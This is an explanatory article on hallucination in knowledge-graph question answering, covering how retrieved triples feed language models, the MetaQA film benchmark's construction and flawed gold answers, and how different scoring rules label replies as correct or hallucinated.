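# Hallucination in knowledge-graph question answering: causes, detection and the MetaQA benchmark

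## Answering questions from a knowledge graph, and what counts as a hallucination

Knowledge-graph question answering means answering questions asked in ordinary language using facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) describe a graph whose nodes represent entities, such as people, films or cities, and whose edges represent the relations between them. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, is a large public example. Many recent systems look up the part of the graph relevant to the question and pass it to a large language model, which writes the answer.

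The model often makes errors even with the facts in its prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, hand-labelled the responses of three such systems on three sets of questions and found hallucinations in an average of 29.65% of responses. The meaning of that figure depends on the definition of hallucination, and researchers do not all use the same one.

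### A small film graph

One fact in a graph is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Eight triples about invented films make a graph small enough to search by hand:

```
(The Salt Road,  directed_by,     Ana Brandt)
(The Salt Road,  starred_actors,  Leo Marsh)
(The Salt Road,  release_year,    1994)
(Night Ferry,    directed_by,     Ana Brandt)
(Night Ferry,    starred_actors,  Iris Cole)
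(Night Ferry,    starred_actors,  Paul Wren)
(Night Ferry,    written_by,      Tom Reyes)
(Glass Harbour,  starred_actors,  Leo Marsh)
```

A search starts from the topic entity, which is the entity that the question names. Each step along a relation is a hop.

"Who directed *The Salt Road*?" takes one hop, from the film along `directed_by` to Ana Brandt. "Which other films did the director of *The Salt Road* direct?" adds a second hop, from Ana Brandt back along `directed_by` to *Night Ferry*. A hop may run against the direction of the relation. "Who acted in the other films by the director of *The Salt Road*?" adds a third hop, along `starred_actors`, and has two correct answers, Iris Cole and Paul Wren. The second hop also leads back to *The Salt Road*, so without the word "other", Leo Marsh would be a correct answer too. Much of the research uses MetaQA, a benchmark of film questions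 that take one, two or three hops.

### From question to answer

A typical system first finds the topic entity by picking out the name in the question and matching it to a node. Matching is harder when several entities share a name.

Next the system retrieves a subgraph, the part of the graph around the topic entity. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, a survey by Lan, He and colleagues (2021), notes that the subgraph grows exponentially with distance from that entity, so systems trim it. One common method ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the topic entity reaches them. The number of hops the subgraph must cover depends on the question. Only three triples lie within one hop of *The Salt Road*. They are enough to answer the one-hop question but not the three-hop one, since neither Iris Cole nor Paul Wren appears in them.

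The system then linearises the subgraph, or writes it out as text. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) write each triple as a short string such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001" and place the list in a fixed prompt, followed by the question. The text keeps every fact but loses the structure of the graph. For example, Ana Brandt is a single node linked to two films in the film graph, but her name appears on two separate lines in the prompt, and the model has to connect them. Li and colleagues add that a list of bare triples lacks the context and repetition that help a model follow ordinary prose.

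Finally, the model answers the question. Li and colleagues instruct it to return only the names of the answer entities. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) further requires the model to choose from the nodes of the subgraph or abstain by replying "unknown".

An older route leaves the answering to the database. The system translates the question into a formal query and runs it. In SPARQL, a standard query language for such graphs, the three-hop question looks roughly like this:

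```
SELECT ?actor WHERE {
  :The_Salt_Road  :directed_by     ?director .
  ?film           :directed_by     ?director .
  ?film           :starred_actors  ?actor .
  FILTER (?film != :The_Salt_Road)
}
```

The query returns Iris Cole and Paul Wren. It cannot return an actor who is not in the graph, and readers can see how it reached the answer. But the query itself can be wrong. With `written_by` in place of `starred_actors`, it returns Tom Reyes. Lan and colleagues compare writing queries with retrieving a subgraph and generating an answer. Queries leave explicit evidence of the reasoning and hold up better when a question is reworded, but they depend on a parser that can express the question, and training examples with hand-written queries are expensive. Systems that retrieve a subgraph are easier to train from questions and answers alone, but their reasoning is hard to inspect and their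 answers suffer when retrieval misses a needed fact.

### What happens inside the model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds to that vector twice, once from its attention part and once from its feed-forward part. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the next token.

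Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them by a formula that Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V
```

Here d is the length of a key. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads. When the model is about to name the director of *The Salt Road*, a head that puts most of its weight on "Ana Brandt" in the prompt can carry that name into the running vector. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) call such heads "copying heads" in *ReDeEP*.

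The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately and does not look back at the prompt. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as follows, with K and V now standing for fixed matrices that the model learned in training:

```
FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V
```

Each row of K responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching row of V raises the probability of certain next tokens. To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that triggered each one most strongly. Annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows. Keys and values matched much more loosely. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most was the actual next token of its key's top passage only about 3.5% of the time,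 though this was far above chance. Later work, such as *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025), nonetheless treats feed-forward layers as a main store of facts. "Memory" is a fair shorthand, but the experiment does not show that any single fact is stored in one place.

Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights. If the training text included reviews of *Glass Harbour*, the feed-forward layers may favour the name of its director, even though no triple in the prompt gives one. The model adds material copied from the prompt and material from memory into the same running vector, and the next token depends on their sum, so memory can override a correct fact in the prompt. Sun and colleagues found this pattern with retrieved text passages, where hallucinations were associated with late feed-forward layers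 that added too much from memory and with copied information that faded as the model wrote.

### Supported by the graph, or true in the world

One can ask of any answer whether the graph supports it, and one can ask whether it is true. The two questions come apart because graphs have gaps and mistakes. Suppose that *The Salt Road* in fact came out in 1995, so that the graph has the wrong year, and that Ana Brandt also directed *Glass Harbour*, which the graph omits. All four combinations are then possible:

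| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Graph supports it** | Who directed *The Salt Road*? "Ana Brandt" | When did *The Salt Road* come out? "1994" |
| **Graph does not support it** | Who directed *Glass Harbour*? "Ana Brandt", from memory | Who directed *Glass Harbour*? "Leo Marsh" |

Here, a hallucination is an answer that the graph does not support as an answer to the question. This definition covers the whole bottom row, including the true answer from memory. That answer serves a user who only wants the director's name, but people use a graph to get answers they can trace and correct. They cannot trace this one, and nothing in the reply distinguishes it from "Leo Marsh".

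Such gaps are common. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reports that Freebase, a large public graph, gave no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, and that film entries sometimes list only the main actors. The paper distinguishes two ways to read a missing triple. Under the closed-world assumption, the triple is false, so nobody directed *Glass Harbour*. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown, which is the more sensible reading here and makes "unknown" the right reply. One missing triple can also affect the answers to several questions. If the graph contained the missing `directed_by` triple, the two-hop question would gain *Glass Harbour* as an answer and the three-hop question would gain Leo Marsh. A model that adds Leo Marsh from memory gives a more complete answer about the world, but the addition counts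 as a hallucination when judged against the graph.

Answers that are supported but false are also common. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a question about the current president of Peru whose answer in the dataset was Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model that names the current president gets no credit.

Researchers define hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as unfaithfulness to a given source, and keeps factuality, or truth about the world, separate. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts both unfaithful and factually wrong output as hallucination. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues argue against combining the two because they need different remedies. Abstaining when unsure, for example, prevents hallucinations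 but adds no knowledge. They illustrate the distinction with a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked what the document says and answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) further divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. Giving 1995 as the year of *The Salt Road* contradicts a triple, while naming Ana Brandt as the director of *Glass Harbour* goes beyond the graph. Bang and colleagues use the labels differently, calling both cases "intrinsic" and reserving "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data.

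For graphs, Zhu and colleagues combine the two tests, formally defining a response as hallucinated if any statement in it is inconsistent with objective facts or with the retrieved subgraph. Under this rule, no release year for *The Salt Road* is acceptable, because 1994 conflicts with the facts and 1995 with the graph. Their figure of 29.65% therefore includes both answers that contradict the graph and answers that repeat its mistakes. Sawczyn and colleagues check each returned entity against the dataset's list of correct answers, one of several scoring rules in use, rather than applying either test directly.

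### Kinds of error

A model might answer the earlier three-hop question, "Who acted in the other films by the director of *The Salt Road*?", with "Clara Dunn", a name that belongs to no node in the graph. This is an invented entity, the easiest kind of hallucination to catch, because looking up the name exposes it. A system can prevent invented entities entirely by making the model choose among existing nodes.

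"Tom Reyes" is harder to catch because he is in the graph and connected to the right film. The answer is wrong because he wrote *Night Ferry* and did not act in it, so the model has reached a real entity by the wrong relation. Zhu and colleagues give an actual case, a question that asks for a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The triples in the prompt identified MarketMakers as a business conference with that sponsor. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, which PLS Inc also sponsored, explaining that it "sounds like a business-focused event".

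If the search stops early, it returns "Ana Brandt" after one hop or "Night Ferry" after two. Each is the correct answer to a shorter question, and both appear in true triples in the prompt.

The last kind arises when the graph holds no answer and the system should have abstained. No triple gives the writer of *The Salt Road*, so the right reply is "unknown". A model that says "Tom Reyes" has given the writer of another film. Allowing a model to abstain does not prevent this. The model that Sawczyn and colleagues tested could always reply "unknown", and did so in 5.8% to 23.1% of its replies on three test sets, but 46.2% to 62.9% of its replies were still entities outside the list of correct answers. Some of those may be right answers missing from the lists, but many errors clearly remained.

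These kinds describe the reply, not its cause. Sawczyn and colleagues name two causes, reliance on parametric memory and invalid reasoning over the relations. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for language models in general, between knowledge-based and logic-based hallucinations. A chain that stops early looks like a reasoning error and an invented name looks like a knowledge error, but the cause is rarely clear from the reply alone. For example, a model that names "Ana Brandt" as the director of *Glass Harbour* could have drawn the name from memory, or guessed it because she was the only director in the prompt.

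Omission is a separate failure from hallucination. If the model answers the three-hop question with "Iris Cole" and leaves out Paul Wren, the answer is incomplete but contains no hallucination, because the graph supports everything in it. The same is true when a model replies "unknown" although the graph has the answer. A checker that examines only the returned names will miss both errors. An answer can also contain a hallucination without omitting anything, as in "Iris Cole, Paul Wren and Tom Reyes", where Tom Reyes is the hallucination.

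## The MetaQA benchmark and its one-, two- and three-hop questions

MetaQA is a benchmark of 407,513 questions about films. Each question has a list of gold answers, the entities labelled correct in the dataset, all of which are nodes in one shared knowledge graph. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the benchmark to test whether a system can chain several facts together. The name is short for "MoviE Text Audio QA". A later hallucination detector, also named MetaQA, is unrelated.

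By the usual measure, MetaQA is nearly solved, and many of its gold answers are open to dispute. It is still useful for studying hallucination because researchers can work out the exact path through the knowledge graph behind every question.

### The film graph

MetaQA's knowledge graph comes from WikiMovies, an earlier set of film questions. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016) introduced WikiMovies to compare three sources of answers: a prepared knowledge base, facts that software extracts from text, and Wikipedia articles themselves. MetaQA stores the knowledge base in a plain text file with one triple per line, such as `Kismet|directed_by|William Dieterle`.

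Shrestha and Kim (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, report that MetaQA's knowledge graph has 134,741 triples, 43,234 entities and nine relations. The relations give a film's director, writer, actors, release year, language, genre, tags, rating on the film site IMDb and number of IMDb votes. Gao, Fodor and Kifer (2019), in *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions*, counted 17,341 distinct films, or about eight triples per film.

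The subject of every triple is a film title. A hop therefore leads either from a film to one of its attributes or from an attribute back to a film, and longer paths alternate between the two. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) reports a median of four triples per entity, but one entity has 4,431. Entities with that many triples are probably common genres or languages. MetaQA's multi-hop questions may end at a genre or a language but never pass through one, which keeps the number of entities on the correct paths fairly small.

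### How the questions came about

The one-hop questions come from WikiMovies, with the topic entity marked in each. To mark it, Zhang and colleagues ran a program that reads each question from left to right and puts square brackets around the longest entity name it finds, as in "[Joe Thomas] appears in which movies". Some entity names are also ordinary words, so the program sometimes marked words that weren't entities. Zhang and colleagues dropped the questions with these errors, so the set is slightly smaller than the WikiMovies original.

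MetaQA's two- and three-hop questions come from templates. There are 21 types of two-hop question. Eighteen start from an actor, writer or director, go to that person's films, and end at the films' actors, writers, directors, release years, languages or genres. The other three start from a film, go to a person who worked on it, and end at that person's films.

The 15 three-hop types all go from a film to a person, then to that person's films, then to an attribute of those films. If the second step finds films the person directed, the question does not end by asking for directors. Zhang and colleagues left out three-hop questions that start from a person because they found them confusing, giving the example "The directors of the movies acted by [@entity] have directed which movies?"

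| Hops | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | actor → film | "[Joe Thomas] appears in which movies" |
| Two | director → film → actor | "Who acted in the films directed by Jerry London?" |
| Two | film → director → film | "Which films share the same director of Vampires Suck?" |
| Three | film → director → film → actor | "Who acted in the films directed by the director of The Road?" |
| Three | film → actor → film → genre | "What types are the films starred by actors in Jack Reacher?" |

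According to the MetaQA documentation, each question type has ten templates, and the generator picked among them at random. The types vary in size. Among the two-hop questions, 11,709 go from a film through its actors to their other films, but only 1,797 ask who co-directed films with a given director. The multi-hop questions use only six of the nine relations, leaving out tags, ratings and vote counts.

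The splits are as follows:

| Questions | Total | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 116,045 | 96,106 | 9,992 | 9,947 |
| Two hops | 148,724 | 118,980 | 14,872 | 14,872 |
| Three hops | 142,744 | 114,196 | 14,274 | 14,274 |

Many questions have more than one gold answer. Of the 39,093 questions in the test sets, 14,834 have exactly one and 7,212 have eleven or more, according to *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

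Zhang and colleagues also made two noisier versions of every question. They made the first by running the question through a translation model, into French and back into English, which changed the wording but kept the entity's name. They made the second by converting the question to audio with Google's text-to-speech service. Most later work uses only the original text.

### Whether the starting film counts as an answer

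A path that starts from a film can lead back to it, as with *The Salt Road* in the previous section's invented graph. MetaQA's questions often leave out "other", as in the *Vampires Suck* question above, so it is unclear from the wording whether the starting film is a correct answer.

The gold lists leave it out. *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries* (2020) describes a model for MetaQA that follows the two relations and then subtracts the starting film:

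```
answers = start.follow(R1).follow(R2) − start
```

In a three-hop question, the same problem arises one step before the end. The wording "acted in the films directed by the director of The Road" leaves it unclear whether the cast of *The Road* itself counts. Gao and colleagues turned the questions into database queries, and for wordings such as "shares a director with" they required the two films to be different. They then compared their results with the gold answers and described the causes of the disagreements. The starting film is not among those causes, which is indirect evidence that the gold lists exclude it here too.

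A plain search of the graph along the right relations also returns the starting film and the entities reached through it. MetaQA counts these extra entities as wrong unless another film also leads to them.

### The first results

Zhang and colleagues scored systems by hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's top-ranked answer is on the gold list. They compared their own system, the variational reasoning network (VRN), with three others:

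| System | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRN | 97.5 | 89.9 | 62.5 |
| Subgraph embeddings | 95.7 | 81.8 | 28.4 |
| Key-value memory network | 95.8 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| Supervised embedding | 54.4 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

VRN treats the topic entity as unknown and considers every entity y that the question q might be about. The probability of an answer a is then

```
P(a | q) = Σ_y P(y | q) · P(a | y, q)
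```

One network takes the question and assigns each entity in the graph a probability of being the topic, P(y | q). For the second factor, VRN takes all entities within a fixed number of hops of y and computes a vector for each, working outwards. On the invented graph, it would compute the vector for *Night Ferry* from the vector for Ana Brandt and the relation `directed_by`. If several links lead to an entity from the previous step, VRN averages their contributions. The resulting vector describes the routes from y to a. Another network turns the question into a vector of the same length, and the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with it gets the highest probability. The training data do not name the topic entity, and exact training over all possible topics is intractable. During training, a helper network therefore predicts the topic from both the question and the answer,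 and is trained towards predictions that make the known answer likely. At test time the answer is unknown, so VRN takes the most probable topic entity and picks the best candidate around it.

The key-value memory network stores each fact as a separate item, with no such map of routes, and looks for items that match the question. Zhang and colleagues gave it every fact within three hops of the topic entity and suggest that the number of facts overwhelmed it, but that may not be the full explanation. The network originally scored 25.1% on two-hop questions and 10.1% on three-hop questions. Later comparisons, including the one in *UniKGQA* (2022), list key-value memory networks at 96.2% on one hop, 82.7% on two and 48.9% on three. The early gap between VRN and this baseline therefore depended a good deal on who ran the baseline and how.

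In a harder setting, Zhang and colleagues labelled the topic entity in only 5% of the questions. VRN's scores fell to 82.0% on one-hop, 75.6% on two-hop and 38.3% on three-hop questions. Rewording the questions by back-translation lowered them only a little further, to 81.3%, 69.7% and 38.0%. On spoken questions, with 20% of the topics labelled, VRN scored 37.0%, 24.6% and 21.1%. Having to find the topic entity thus lowered VRN's scores much more than rewording did, and the standard version removes that difficulty by marking the entity in brackets.

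### What the splits do not test

The test questions differ from the training questions, but they mostly concern the same entities. Zhang and colleagues reported how much of the test set is new:

| Share of the test set that is new | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 20.6% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Entity pairs | 34.5% | 28.6% | 32.2% |

About two thirds of the entity pairs (a topic entity and an answer) in the test set also appear in training, so a system can often answer by memorizing which entities go together. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out themselves and warned that such a system would probably do badly on new pairs. Their supervised embedding baseline does little more than memorize pairs, and it scored 28.9% on three-hop questions, ahead of the key-value memory network.

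Memorising pairs alone does not explain the high scores, since VRN scored more than twice as high as memorisation did on the same questions. The same two entities can also be paired in several question types, so a remembered pair does not always fit the question. But a system could still score high on the full test set by partly remembering the graph instead of following it. Reporting results separately for new and familiar pairs would help distinguish the two.

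A language model may also remember answers from its general training. Shrestha and Kim measured this by giving models the test questions without the graph and allowing up to 50 answers per question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, named at least one gold answer for 56.0% of one-hop questions, 24.7% of two-hop questions and 20.9% of three-hop questions. For Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, the figures were 32.0%, 11.1% and 11.1%. Larger and newer models may well answer more questions from memory. The figures also understate how much the models remember, because a true answer that is missing from the graph is not counted. Still, neither model could have come close to a good multi-hop score from memory.

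The splits also do not test new wording, because all the two- and three-hop templates occur in both training and test questions. The brackets supply the topic entity, and some systems also receive the number of hops, as Shrestha and Kim's does in its prompt. A system given both only has to match a two-hop question to one of 21 possible sequences of relations, or a three-hop question to one of 15, and then look up the answer in the database.

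Ren and colleagues found that every MetaQA question can be answered from the graph. A reply of "unknown" is therefore always wrong, and a system loses nothing by guessing when it is unsure. Some researchers delete half the triples to create gaps, but the standard version does not test whether a model abstains when it should.

### Errors in the gold answers

Gao and colleagues judged 21.37% of the two-hop test questions and 56.48% of the three-hop test questions to have wrong gold answers. Most of the errors come from films that share a title. For example, the graph contains three films called *Jane Eyre*. The text file groups each film's triples in a block, which makes it possible to tell the three apart, but MetaQA's generator matched films by title alone and so merged them. As a result, the gold answer to a question about who acted alongside someone in the first *Jane Eyre* lists the casts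 of all three.

The researchers' figures include some errors that they suspected but did not confirm. A program identified the shared-title errors, which account for 1,707 two-hop and 4,705 three-hop questions. The researchers inspected about half of the remaining suspected errors by hand and found MetaQA wrong each time. The confirmed errors alone affect about 16% of two-hop and 44% of three-hop test questions.

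Whether these answers are wrong also depends on what a node represents. The gold answers follow from the graph if each node is a name, because there is then one *Jane Eyre* node with three casts, but not if each node is a film. Systems that load the file in the simplest way treat nodes as names, so they reproduce the gold answers exactly. This explains how a system can score 100% on a test in which half the answers are supposedly wrong. A model can also get full credit for returning an actor from the wrong *Jane Eyre*, although no single film connects the two people.

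Other errors in MetaQA are harder to defend. Some films have numbers for titles, such as *1941* and *2010*, and the generator failed to distinguish these from release years. For the question about the release years of films directed by Thomas Mann, the gold answer is 1971, the year of *Death in Venice*, but the graph lists Mann as that film's writer, not its director. A model that gave this answer would be hallucinating, in the sense that it reached a real entity through the wrong relation, but the answer would be scored as correct.

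The Mann question resembles a slip in the original paper, where Zhang and colleagues give examples of each question type. Their example for the path from writer to film to year is "When did the movies directed by Paul Linke release?", which asks about a director. Their example for the path from actor to film to director is "Who co-starred with Carlo Ninchi?", which asks for actors. The second mismatch may be only a misprint in the table, but the Mann question suggests that at least the first kind also occurs in the data. The near-perfect scores of later systems imply that such questions are rare.

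Gao and colleagues released a corrected version, but later papers generally report scores on the original. Newer benchmarks can avoid the problem of shared names. *Theseus in the Graph* (2026) also builds one- to three-hop questions from templates, but takes its facts from Wikidata and keeps each entity's unique identifier alongside its name. One of its question sets contains only questions with a single valid answer, such as who founded the fashion house Miu Miu, and another keeps every valid answer.

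### Near-perfect scores from very few examples

Scores rose quickly after 2017. By 2021 *TransferNet*, which starts from the topic entity and passes scores along the relations that match the question, reached 97.5% on one hop and 100% on two and three. *UniKGQA* attributes such results to the small number of hand-made templates and the nine relations, which make it easy to learn which words go with which relation. To examine this further, the paper used only one training question per template, which cut the training sets from 329,282 questions to 521 (161 one-hop, 210 two-hop and 150 three-hop). There are ten templates for each of the 21 two-hop and 15 three-hop question types, so the more than 230,000 multi-hop training questions use only 360 templates.

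Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023), in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs*, needed only slightly more. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to translate questions into Prolog, a programming language for logic. The model replaces the entity's name with a placeholder and writes one condition per hop. For "Which movies directed by [ENT] were written by whom?" the program is

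```
directed_by_reverse(ENT, X), written_by(X, Y)
```

A Prolog engine then puts the name back and finds every Y that meets both conditions. After training on 1,000 annotated questions, the system scored 100% hits@1 on all the test questions. With 250, it scored 98.67%, 97.77% and 100%. These are the best of five runs with different random samples. The annotations came from the path that MetaQA supplies with each question, which most other systems do not use in training.

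Three-hop questions were the easiest for this system because, Madani and colleagues explain, their wording varies least. But they were the hardest for VRN, which had to search a larger part of the graph to answer them. When an exact program does the searching, extra hops add almost no difficulty, and the system only has to interpret the question. Gao and colleagues got a similar result in 2019 without a neural network. They taught a rule-based parser from 88 sentences, after which it could parse every multi-hop question in the dataset. They claim 100% accuracy, having checked by hand that each kind of query matched its English wording.

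Recent systems use large language models and need little or no training on MetaQA. Shrestha and Kim use the model to list the relations to follow, in order, and an ordinary program to do the search. Ren and colleagues do something similar, with nine worked examples in the prompt. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) presents M-ER, a system that uses a language model to guide a step-by-step search.

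| System | Year | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TransferNet* | 2021 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| *UniKGQA*, best version | 2022 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Madani and colleagues | 2023 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shrestha and Kim, with GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.0 |
| Ren and colleagues | 2026 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| M-ER | 2026 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Shrestha and Kim, like Ren and colleagues, count a question as correct if any returned entity is on the gold list, which is more lenient than hits@1. When Ren and colleagues required the returned set to match the gold list exactly, their score fell from 99.75% to 67.1% over all hops, and to 53.0% on three hops. Almost every miss contained all the gold answers plus one or two extra entities. Failing to remove the starting film would produce such errors, though Ren and colleagues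 do not say what caused the extra entities.

Three-hop planning is hard for some models. In Shrestha and Kim's tests, using Qwen3-30B for planning gave 98.8% on two-hop questions but only 49.5% on three-hop questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 23.0% to 86.3% on three-hop questions after training on plans that GPT-5-mini wrote. Systems in which the language model itself steps through the graph also lose accuracy as the number of hops increases. The M-ER paper measured StructGPT, one such system, at 94.7%, 94.3% and 79.6% on one-, two- and three-hop questions.

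### What MetaQA is still good for

A new record on MetaQA is now weak evidence that one system is better than another. The benchmark is still useful for controlled experiments because the dataset includes a file listing each question's type, which determines the path through the graph. From the topic entity and the path, a researcher can compute every intermediate entity and triple that the answer depends on.

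This makes it possible to locate an error. If a needed triple is missing from the retrieved subgraph, the retrieval failed. If all the triples are in the prompt and the model still answers wrongly, it failed to use them correctly. The wrong answer often shows what happened. No three-hop question in MetaQA asks for a film, so a model that replies with a film title has probably stopped a step early. If a question asks who acted in certain films and the model names someone who wrote them, it probably found the right films but followed the wrong final relation. For questions that people wrote freely about a large graph, someone would have to work out the intended path by hand before making either diagnosis.

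Ren and colleagues tested one system on six benchmarks and used MetaQA as the control, because its graph is complete and the topic entity is always identifiable. They could therefore attribute the system's remaining errors on MetaQA to its reading of the question. For a system that passes linearised triples to a language model, the same setup isolates the model's mistakes, provided that the researcher's gold paths treat shared titles and the starting film as MetaQA does.

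## How an answer is scored as right or hallucinated

Researchers usually compare each reply with the dataset's gold answers by a fixed rule and count whatever fails as wrong or hallucinated. They rarely read every reply to see whether the graph supports it. A reply can pass one rule and fail another, and the gold answers are often faulty. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that built MetaQA) checked samples from the two most widely used datasets by hand and judged only about half of the entries correct.

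### One reply under four rules

Suppose the invented film graph were larger, and ten actors had appeared in the films that it lists as directed by Ana Brandt. All ten are gold answers to "Who acted in the films directed by Ana Brandt?" A model replies:

```
Iris Cole, Tom Reyes, Leo Marsh, Nina Holt, Paul Wren
```

Iris Cole, Leo Marsh and Paul Wren are on the gold list. Tom Reyes wrote *Night Ferry* but did not act in it. Nina Holt acted only in *Glass Harbour*, which the graph does not link to Ana Brandt.

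| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | Is the top-ranked answer on the gold list? | Pass, because Iris Cole comes first |
| Exact match | Is the returned set identical to the gold set? | Fail |
| Token F1 | How much do the words of the reply and the gold answers overlap? | 0.4 |
| Node label | Is each returned entity on the gold list? | Three correct, two hallucinated |

Hits@1 comes from systems that rank every candidate. A language model only writes a list, so its score depends on which name it writes first. The same five names would fail if Tom Reyes came first. Some researchers use "Hits@1" for a looser test. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives full credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in the result of a single search, so any one of the three right names would be enough.

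F1 combines precision and recall:

```
precision = 3 / 5  = 0.6
recall    = 3 / 10 = 0.3
F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4
```

Token F1, which comes from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, counts words instead of entities. Here both methods give the same score if every name has two words and no two names share a word.

The node label is the rule that Sawczyn and colleagues use. For a returned entity a and a gold set A*, it is

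```
y(a) = 0 if a is in A*, otherwise 1
```

where 1 means hallucinated. It judges each name separately, so one reply can contain both correct and hallucinated answers.

In their 2025 study of MetaQA's one-hop questions, Li and colleagues instead gave each reply a single label, truthful if it matched exactly or had a token F1 of at least 0.3, and hallucinated otherwise. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, keeps this rule. The reply above counts as truthful under it, although two of its five names are wrong. The 2025 paper also says the labels used to train its hallucination detector came from exact match alone, which would make the same reply hallucinated.

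### What each rule hides

Hits@1 scores only the first name in an answer, and the looser version counts the answer as right if any name is correct, even if the others are wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that relying on this score could hide systems that return too many answers, and that later papers added precision, recall and F1 for this reason.

Exact match has the opposite weakness, since a reply that names nine of the ten actors with no errors fails just as a reply that names none does. The node label does not penalize omissions.

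The 0.3 threshold can accept wrong names and reject a correct reply. If the scorer joins all ten gold names into one text, a reply with three right names and seven wrong ones scores exactly 0.3 and passes. "Iris Cole" alone scores only 0.18 and counts as hallucinated, although nothing in it is wrong. Another common method compares the reply with each gold name and keeps the best score. "Iris Cole" then scores 1, but the five-name reply still passes, with 0.33. A hallucination rate based on this threshold is therefore hard to compare with one based on node labels, even for the same model and questions.

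Scoring can also reject a correct answer that uses a different name from the gold answer. Zhang and colleagues give the question "What is the Australian dollar called?", whose gold answer is "AUD". Exact match rejects "Australian dollar". It also rejects "Mobile, Alabama" when the gold answer is "Mobile". Token F1 accepts "Mobile, Alabama", with a score of 0.67, but gives "Australian dollar" no credit because it shares no word with "AUD". Token F1 can also accept a wrong answer. If the only gold answer were "Tom Hanks", "Tom Reyes" would score 0.5 and pass the threshold.

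Scoring nodes avoids this problem when the model must choose from the graph's nodes. A system that answers in free text needs an extra step to match its words to nodes. Sawczyn and colleagues tested such a system and used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, for the matching, so its mistakes can produce false labels.

None of the rules can score a correct answer as right if it is missing from the gold list. If the graph does not support the answer either, it still counts as a hallucination here. But gold lists also omit answers that the graph does support, and the node label then wrongly marks these as hallucinated.

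### WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and PUGG

Most studies of hallucination in this field use at least one of three other datasets.

WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) contains questions that people typed into a search engine, collected through Google Suggest. Crowdworkers supplied the original answers, and a later version added a formal query over Freebase for each question. Most questions need one or two hops.

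ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) builds on WebQSP. A program added conditions to WebQSP's queries and turned the results into stilted English, which crowdworkers then reworded. Questions may combine several facts, make a comparison, or ask for the largest or earliest of a group. Some need four hops.

Sawczyn and others released PUGG, a Polish dataset over Wikidata, in 2024. Some of its questions come from Google Suggest, and others from templates that people reworded. Researchers can use it to test whether a result holds in another language and on another graph.

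| | MetaQA | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Film facts | Freebase | Freebase | Wikidata |
| Wording | Mostly templates | Search queries | Generated, then reworded | Search queries and reworded templates |
| Test questions | 39,093 | 1,639 | 3,531 | 1,081 |
| Gold answers per test question | One for 38%, eleven or more for 18% | 10.2 on average | 1.9 on average | 1.8 on average |
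| Judged correct in the 2025 audit | 20% of 60 | 52% of 100 | 49.33% of 300 | Not included |

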